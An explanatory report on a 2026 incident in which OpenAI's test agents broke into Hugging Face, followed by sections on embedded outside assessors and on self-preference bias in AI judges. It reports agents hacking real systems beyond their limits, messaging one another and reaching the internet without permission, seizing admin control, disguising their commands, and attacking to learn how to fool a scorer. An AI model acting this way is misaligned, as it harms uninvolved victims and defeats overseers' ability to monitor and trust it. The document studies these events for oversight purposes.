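OpenAI made the connection almost by accident on July 20, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. The staff contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server, which gave it a clue to the attacker's identity, but it had not publicly named a suspect.

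The two replaced credentials are also a small check on Hugging Face's analysis from before the companies compared their findings. OpenAI's August report later described much the same sequence of events inside Hugging Face's systems, but that agreement is weaker evidence because OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's timeline.

OpenAI made its announcement one day after it found the link. If its account is right, most of the five-day delay came from failing to notice what its agents had done rather than from deciding to keep quiet. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). This fits OpenAI's dates, since Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by July 16.

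OpenAI (2026) wrote in the July announcement that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". The August report supports this only for OpenAI's own network, where the alert came three days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

OpenAI had also missed earlier signs:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission.
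- On June 27, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run and decided that they did not need to stop it.
- On July 5, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal system. They repaired it, and the tests resumed on July 7.

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response.

Hugging Face could not have found any of these signs in its own logs, however good its model was, because only OpenAI's records could show what OpenAI knew and when.

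### Who examined OpenAI's account

OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the agents had done on OpenAI's network, at Hugging Face and elsewhere. CrowdStrike also helped OpenAI's outside lawyers, and in April OpenAI had named it as a participant in Trusted Access for Cyber. CrowdStrike was advising a client, though these ties don't make its work unreliable. When OpenAI described the two outside reviews on July 29, it said that METR and Redwood Research would publish their findings, but did not say that CrowdStrike would.

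METR and Redwood had much more freedom to publish. Their report runs to 91 pages, compared with 37 for OpenAI's, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back twice in August, first to answer their questions about the data and then to provide a more complete set of transcripts. By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

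OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty of these in the published version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. Delangue had asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records, according to eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*. Readers can check METR's interpretation only against the published extracts.

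Even the full transcripts were not completely reliable. In about 7% of those METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran, though only on a small scale. METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it called "often-unreliable". Hugging Face matched the intruders' logs with its own platform records, which helps protect against such disguises, but an auditor who sees only the developer's transcripts can't do this.

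The scope was the larger limit. The Decoder reported that METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. But OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine the agents' behaviour, mostly between July 7 and July 13. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's investigation and its planned repairs. It also excluded confirming the claims in OpenAI's technical report, which METR did not see before publication.

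Under Brundage and colleagues' definition, this was an outside assessment, not an audit of OpenAI's account. It gives good independent evidence about what the agents did in one week, but none about why OpenAI let the tests continue after the June alert.

### Where the accounts differ

The clearest disagreement is over why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face concluded that they did it to steal the solutions to their test, and OpenAI gave the same explanation in July. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents did it mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

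Many agents already had the right answers but wrongly believed the scorer would also check whether they had found them in the intended way, so they looked for a way to fool it. METR could see this in the agents' reasoning, but Hugging Face had mainly a record of their actions, which fits either explanation.

OpenAI's August publications fall between the two. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions and other material relevant to their tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, acknowledges that many agents kept attacking after they had the answers, because of their mistaken belief about the scorer, but still calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver". The disagreement is therefore partly about emphasis, but it matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better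 would not stop an agent that already has them and is trying to fool the scorer.

The accounts agree that tasks the agents could not solve led them to misbehave. METR found that agents usually began looking for ways to cheat after unknowingly receiving an impossible task. OpenAI calculated that its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents in those discussions, about 700 of which joined the attack.

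### Whether a provider was protecting itself

The models refused because their safeguards reacted to material that looked like an attack. The refusals can't have been a company's attempt to block an investigation of itself, because the models were Anthropic's and the intruding agents were those of OpenAI, its main rival. Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were when it asked for help, and there is no sign that Anthropic knew either.

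Hugging Face later named two models that had refused, both made by Anthropic. Its first disclosure referred to "providers" in the plural, so it may have tried other companies' models too.

A conflict of interest could still arise without anyone intending it. If Hugging Face had used an OpenAI model, it would have sent evidence of the attack to OpenAI before either company knew that OpenAI was responsible. If that model had refused, OpenAI's safeguards would have slowed an investigation of OpenAI. Anthropic later found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic would have had the same conflict if a victim had asked Claude to analyse one of those break-ins.

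### Whether Hugging Face could have had vetted access

Diana Kelley, Noma Security's security chief, argued that no leading provider offered legitimate incident responders a verified way around the safeguards, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026). Her claim was too strong, because OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program were already running.

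OpenAI announced on July 21 that it had brought Hugging Face into its programme, so Hugging Face was not in it when the attack happened. It is less clear whether Hugging Face had applied to Anthropic's programme. The July disclosure mentions no application to either company. If Hugging Face never applied, the refusals show what happens to an unapproved user, but they are little evidence of how well the vetting programmes worked.

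Approval might not have solved the whole problem, because such programmes often cover only some of a provider's models, according to the security vendor PromptArmor. In July, Anthropic's programme covered Opus but not yet Fable. Opus with fewer refusals might still have been good enough for this job, since GLM-5.2 was good enough.

Kelley's complaint is fairer if it means that someone already under attack had no route. Hugging Face published its disclosure three days after the attack ended. Even a two-day wait for approval, Anthropic's current target for Defense Access, would have taken up most of those three days. Approval had to be in place before the attack to be useful.

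### What changed for incident responders

OpenAI's first step was to admit Hugging Face to Trusted Access and help it use OpenAI's models to improve its defences. It also encouraged other defenders to apply. Both companies later reorganised their programmes into the tiers described earlier, the lowest of which cover incident response. These changes would help a company in Hugging Face's position that applied in advance, but the timing alone doesn't show that the incident caused them.

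Maundrill (2026) reported in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* that in August OpenAI was also strengthening safeguards for its most advanced models because of their growing hacking ability. Approved responders may therefore have better access than before July, but others may meet more refusals.

Changes to OpenAI's own monitoring could help victims more directly. When its monitors flag worrying behaviour by an agent, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also deciding who has authority to coordinate warnings to affected outsiders.

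OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this incident, so it may work less well on a different one. METR and Redwood did not assess the planned repairs.

The refusals continued, and in late August Cisco Talos was still warning that restrictive models hampered responders during live incidents. At the end of September, TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) described security companies that combined several providers' models or ran open-weight ones themselves. Hugging Face had similarly advised defenders in July to have a model they could run on their own machines chosen and vetted before they needed it.

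## The record of outside assessment at the leading AI companies

Outside assessors gained much deeper access to Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026. Six METR staff now work inside Anthropic with nearly the same access as employees, and four organisations have agreed to narrower assessments inside OpenAI. METR has sharply criticised Anthropic's evidence in published reviews, but the companies still choose their assessors, redact the assessors' reports and can end the arrangements. So far, limits on evidence and publication have hampered these assessors more visibly than limits on AI tools.

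### How much an auditor takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's word and examines more of the company.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system | Much of the information the company supplies | Peak of current practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
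| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information | Fewer of the company's statements | Recommended near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes | Less again, but the auditor still can't rule out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same range, with methods that would expose serious deception | Very little | Not yet feasible |

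If a company claims to monitor everything its AI agents do on its network, an auditor at AAL-1 might test the monitor on some examples but accept the company's word about where it runs. At AAL-2, the auditor could also interview staff and check internal records. The auditor could rule out forgery of those records by the company only at AAL-4.

Most assessments in January used only public information and products. The better ones tested models shortly before release. OpenAI has given outsiders early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of deception, hacking and long unsupervised work.

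Tests like these come too late to catch some failures, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face well before any final pre-release check. Much of the risk also depends on a company's monitoring and procedures, which testing the model alone does not cover. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded assessor, but the Hugging Face case supports its argument.

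### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive it. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

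METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic has given up any veto over them (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require narrow redactions.

Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Amodei had made the same comparison in September, and Gyges (2026) rejected it then in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, because a bank can't send its examiners away, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Giving up the veto answers part of this criticism, but Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

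Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. One of them, the consulting firm Accenture, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) says that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

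### Four pilots inside OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Amodei's pledge on September 12. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, covers four organisations, each working within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

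| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Particular terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice; six staff for four months | Two public reports; OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks; six weeks from early December | No publication of results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
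| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI chose credible assessors without being forced to, but argues that the pilots don't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators but which doesn't require giving them an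 employee's access.

Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. Its staff will see the written reasoning of several models, including at least one internal model, along with selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI must also approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

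Transluce has protections too. It will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee, which oversees OpenAI's management, will receive the full report without redactions, including any findings that management keeps from the public.

Apollo's terms also restrict its use of what OpenAI staff tell it. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it some other way. The rule guards against gossip and honest mistakes, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether its staff's disclosures are published. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

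Goodfire's work looks least like an independent assessment. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work for OpenAI and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an idea Goodfire reportedly turned down. Its work could still make training safer, but that is a different purpose from giving outsiders conclusions they can rely on.

Brundage and colleagues made their judgement about AAL-1 before any of these arrangements existed. The access METR has at Anthropic probably meets much of what AAL-2 requires, because METR can check statements against internal evidence and look beyond a single model. OpenAI's pilots go deeper than ordinary pre-release testing, but each covers a chosen question, so none assesses the whole company.

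### Assessors' use of the companies' models

An embedded assessor rarely has to apply for a restricted-access programme, because the company that invited the assessor can supply a model directly, as OpenAI did when METR investigated the Hugging Face intrusion. METR's staff at Anthropic can use internal tools, and OpenAI has promised Apollo the tools and computing power it needs for independent testing.

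Transluce's terms allow it to test OpenAI's models and to run some of its own tools on them. They fall short of a right to use the company's strongest model, because they leave open whether Transluce's staff may also use the models to read the large number of transcripts they will receive. Transluce makes software for analysing agents' behaviour, so it may manage without OpenAI's models, but a smaller assessor might not.

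Accepting a company's tools creates the dependence that the fifth step of the argument describes. Anthropic writes that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate, but METR's team uses Anthropic's equipment and workspace, and Transluce will use OpenAI's devices, infrastructure and computing power. These arrangements make sense for security, because neither company wants its unreleased models on equipment it doesn't control. They also mean that an assessor that fell out with the company would lose its tools, evidence and workspace at the same time.

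Refusals are a minor problem that the host company can fix for embedded assessors, but they remain a serious problem for outsiders whom no company has invited.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its published risk reports, Anthropic argues, claim by claim, that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of these reports, and its reviews are the best evidence of what an assessor with private information can add.

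The August 2026 report includes a long section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), its main claims include:

- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
- The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
- Unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely.
- Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other forms of misalignment.

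Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

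This is less reassuring than simple agreement would have been. If the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough to do much harm, that reason weakens with each more capable model. The argument for low risk would then have to rest on safeguards and training, which METR found the least convincing parts of Anthropic's case.

Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of its report. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Other readers can't examine those examples themselves.

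The review came out five days after Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access, but the reviewers worked without that access, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. They described their review as "relatively lightweight". Under the older terms, Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it did neither. METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

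METR (2026) reached a similar verdict in an earlier review of Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence either way, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since, including METR's own tests of the model. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

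In November METR had far more material to read, but Anthropic also removed far more from METR's report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help rival developers. METR was allowed to say that there were redactions and whether they mattered, so it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

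Despite those redactions, the public learned how close Anthropic's estimate of its AI-driven research speedup was to twofold. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that the speedup was considerable but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. From one indicator in that version, METR calculated a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was literally true, but it did not tell readers that the estimate was so close to two.

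In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of mid-July was low. It also said that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had little basis for that judgement.

METR has accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the overall level of risk in each review, while faulting the evidence. Those criticisms are evidence against the view that METR is too close to the company to criticise it. But METR has not reported a finding that threatened a major product launch, so these reviews can't show whether it would publish one.

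### Accidents during outside tests

In the summer of 2026, models attacked real systems while outside testers were assessing the models. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, with the developers' agreement, to measure the models' full capabilities.

On July 25 AISI began a test in which agents had to break into simulated networks. It gave them live internet access so they could download tools, as real attackers would. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's limits that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI counted 19 events in all, and OpenAI reported that two involved its GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model reused an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed online. In the other, it put attack code on a publicly accessible server,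 though the setup did not work.

AISI had not told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet, and it named this as a possible cause. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

Irregular's tests of OpenAI's models were connected to the internet by mistake, although Irregular had told the models they were offline. The invented name of their target happened to match a real website, and a model broke into that site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. OpenAI reports that the model exploited a basic weakness and also found and used login details for the site. Irregular paused the tests and added safeguards.

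Anthropic found similar cases in tests built by one outside partner. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three break-ins but missed a fourth, from January. Staff found that one in August while gathering transcripts for METR, so preparing for an outside review improved the company's own account before the review began. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

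Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to the testers' poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A more tightly sealed test might not have revealed these tendencies in the models.

The incidents give developers a sound reason to set conditions on testing. OpenAI announced a review of how it decides on scope, internet access and lowered safeguards for outside testers. Sensible rules on isolation and monitoring would protect people who never agreed to take part in a test. The review could also give OpenAI more say over which tests outsiders run, since a tester who wants an unfiltered model has to ask OpenAI for it.

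### The White House request about UK testing

Britain's AISI has usually tested leading models before their release. On September 22 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold the new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them.

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) summarises the report. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official justified it by saying "they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. Kelly asked both companies for confirmation, but neither had replied. It was the second time that month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

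AISI continued to work with American developers after the request. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra by early December. But AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra after the model's release in mid-November. The results could warn defenders, but they came too late to inform public debate about whether OpenAI should release the model.

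The export order in June named only Anthropic's models, but the September request covered new models from both companies. A second supplier offers little protection against a country's government when nearly all the leading hosted models come from that country.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. In *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*, Abdullahi (2026) noted that the case raised questions about independent testing.

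OpenAI accused three safety researchers it fired of a "breach of trust" and said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety.

Both accounts could be true. A company has to be able to stop employees from sharing its secrets, and a researcher can break a reasonable rule for a good reason. A fair judgement would depend on what the three shared, with whom, and whether they had tried an approved route first.

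Whoever was right about the dismissals, employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs over confidential information may say less to assessors, even those the company has approved. This matters to auditors because interviews are one of the main advantages of working inside a company. OpenAI's embedded assessments now include a formal procedure for discussions with employees, which could reassure staff that they are allowed to talk, if they trust OpenAI not to punish them for what they say.

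### Legal protection and legal duties

People who test AI systems without an invitation risk losing their accounts, because a provider may treat an attempt to get around its safeguards as a violation of its rules. They may also break the law if they enter a computer system without permission. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors", promises or laws that protect people who test in good faith.

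The proposed legal protection for good-faith testers has two conditions. Testers would have to follow established best practices, and the protection must not leave a gap in liability. The accident at Irregular shows why the second condition matters. If the law excused every good-faith tester from all liability, the owner of the website that the model attacked might have nobody to hold responsible.

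A safe harbour stops a company from punishing a tester, but it doesn't require the company to give anyone access. The White House Accord contains a promise to work with outsiders, and both Amodei's and Altman's pledges were voluntary. The Illinois law goes further because it requires large developers to have an auditor from 2028.

### Few companies, and few assessors

Having only a few leading developers has made some assessments easier. Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, METR, a small non-profit, examined the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise, which it could not have done at forty companies in that time. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies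 had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

Competition among a few well-known companies may also have improved the terms of outside assessment. Altman promised embedded evaluators in response to Amodei's pledge, and within days critics could compare OpenAI's pilots with Anthropic's arrangement. Weak terms would have attracted less notice in a market of many obscure developers.

But each company also matters more to its assessors. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and losing either would greatly reduce what it can see of the industry. Concern for such relationships had already influenced its report on the Hugging Face intrusion. Because METR works inside two direct rivals, each also has a reason to guard its secrets more closely. Anthropic said its November redactions were needed to keep information from other developers, which include OpenAI.

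AI developers also rely on a small number of outside assessors. Irregular reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same test environment, so one faulty setup caused accidents with several companies' models. If such a fault had distorted test scores instead of letting models onto the internet, it could have misled several developers and their regulators.

None of these public records shows a company ending an assessment because it disliked a finding. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company with a veto could stop a hostile review before outsiders knew it existed. Anthropic's decision to give up its veto over METR's reports therefore matters more than the fact that it did not veto METR's October review. Readers of future reports will at least be able to see redactions and ask about them.

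## Experiments on using AI models as auditors of AI models

Auditors now use AI models to write tests of other models, run them and grade the results. The graders often come from the companies whose models are being tested. In several recent experiments, models gave their own answers higher scores than other models did, though the size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes, so a second company's model catches fewer of the faults the first one missed than an auditor might expect. These findings support the claim that relying on providers' tools can weaken an audit, but they come from question-answering and similar tasks, not from real audits.

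### Tools for automated audits

Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for testing how models behave, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short "seed" instruction describing a situation to test. According to Anthropic's announcement, an auditor model then talks to the model under test, invents tools and their results, and can rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it from 0 to 1 on traits such as deception.

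In the tests described in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each acted as the auditor on 181 seeds, producing 362 transcripts for every model tested. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 graded each transcript, so all the judges came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 got the best results, while Grok 4, whose maker supplied no judge, stood out for deceiving users. Anthropic published average scores, which don't show whether each judge scored its own company's models more favorably. The ranking may well be right even so, and Anthropic examined the transcripts behind the Grok result.

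Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and AISI has made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, to keep it independent of any AI company, but anyone who runs it still has to choose an auditor model and a judge model.

*Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's free framework for building tests, lets users choose which models do the grading. According to its documentation, a user can pick one model, or have several grade independently and let the software combine their grades. An auditor can therefore replace a provider's model with a rival's or an open-weight one without rebuilding the test.

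The choice of grader matters because a grader may be evaluating models made by its own developer. In METR's investigation at OpenAI, an OpenAI model searched transcripts of OpenAI's agents for misconduct.

### Early evidence of self-preference

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output higher than it deserves. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 to compare summaries of news articles without telling them who had written each one. All three favoured their own summaries over those by people and other models. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own summaries more accurately, self-preference rose with their accuracy, which suggested that models favour text because they recognise it as their own.

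A model that writes better summaries than other models should prefer its own. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with checkable answers to separate deserved preference from bias, and found that much of the self-preference in strong models was deserved. But strong models favoured their own wrong answers more than weak models favoured theirs.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) identified another problem with the earlier measurements. A model that can't solve a question may also be unable to tell which answer is right, so it sometimes votes for its own wrong answer by chance. To control for this, the researchers replaced the judge's poor answer with an equally poor one from another model and counted how often the judge voted for that instead. Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference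 exceeded this control.

After the correction, the original finding about GPT-4 no longer held. On one of the two sets of news articles, GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries 49.2% of the time, 17.8 percentage points less often than it voted for inferior summaries by other models. Llama 3.3 70B still showed bias on a general-knowledge test, where it was 23.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a wrong answer if the answer was its own.

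### Self-preference in newer models

Roytburg and colleagues mostly tested models from 2023 and 2024. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight newer ones on 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

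If a model ranks its own answer third and the other judges rank it fourth on average, its self-preference is one place. Both rankings are of the same answer, so a model is not counted as biased merely because it writes well.

| Judge | Self-preference, in places | Share of rival answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 73.7% |
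| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 18.8% |

The average bias was 1.22 places out of a possible seven. Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked itself first, but the other judges usually did too, so most of that preference was justified. Qwen 3.8 27B usually ranked itself near the bottom, but still slightly too high. In simulated consultations with patients, the average bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

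The doctors' review of the answers is incomplete, so the study doesn't show whether a model or the seven other models judged an answer more accurately. The study also lacks the control that Roytburg and colleagues used. A model that has wrongly learned that a drug is safe will write that in its answer, and may then mark the answer as correct because of the same error, without favouring its own work. An auditor would miss the fault whether the cause was this error or favouritism.

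GPT-5.6 Sol, the model METR used at OpenAI, had the largest bias of the eight models. That is a reason to be cautious about using it on OpenAI's transcripts, but it is not evidence that METR's conclusions were too favorable. Ranking medical answers differs from searching logs for misconduct, and METR's investigators did not simply accept what their agents reported.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested something closer to finding faults by asking models whether computer programs would pass particular tests, then running the programs to check. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark the result as a pass if it had written the program. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the ratio was 1.8. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time overall, so the ratio of 20 describes a small number of errors. GPT-5's bugs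 may also be harder to spot than those of weaker models, although Pombal and colleagues report that the general pattern remains after controlling for difficulty and the judge's ability.

### Style, labels and model families

AI judges seem to favor answers from their own model family partly because the style is familiar. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four families of open-weight models and never let a model grade its own answers. Judges still gave answers from their own family 6.7 percentage points more support than other judges gave the same answers. The wording of those answers was also about twice as predictable to them. Accounting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%.

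Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested for self-preference when judges had no prose to recognise. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then graded one another's choices. Self-preference disappeared after the researchers corrected for quality and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

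The judges' bias toward their own selections returned when the researchers added labels. Judges rated a selection about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when told it was "your own selection" than when told it came from "another language model", regardless of who had actually made it. An auditor should therefore hide such labels, but that won't be enough to remove the bias. In Ansari and colleagues' study, judges showed most of their bias even when they saw no names, and showing the names slightly reduced it.

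Transcripts of AI agents often contain long passages of the model's own reasoning, which could be familiar to a judge model from the same family. A plain list of commands contains less prose and may be safer to give to such a judge, though none of these studies tested this.

### Shared errors between companies' models

An auditor can avoid self-preference by using another company's model, but that model may have the same blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

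In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI judges favor models similar to themselves. They used nine models to judge 39 others and measured how similar each pair's answers were. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the researchers found that more capable models made mistakes that were more alike.

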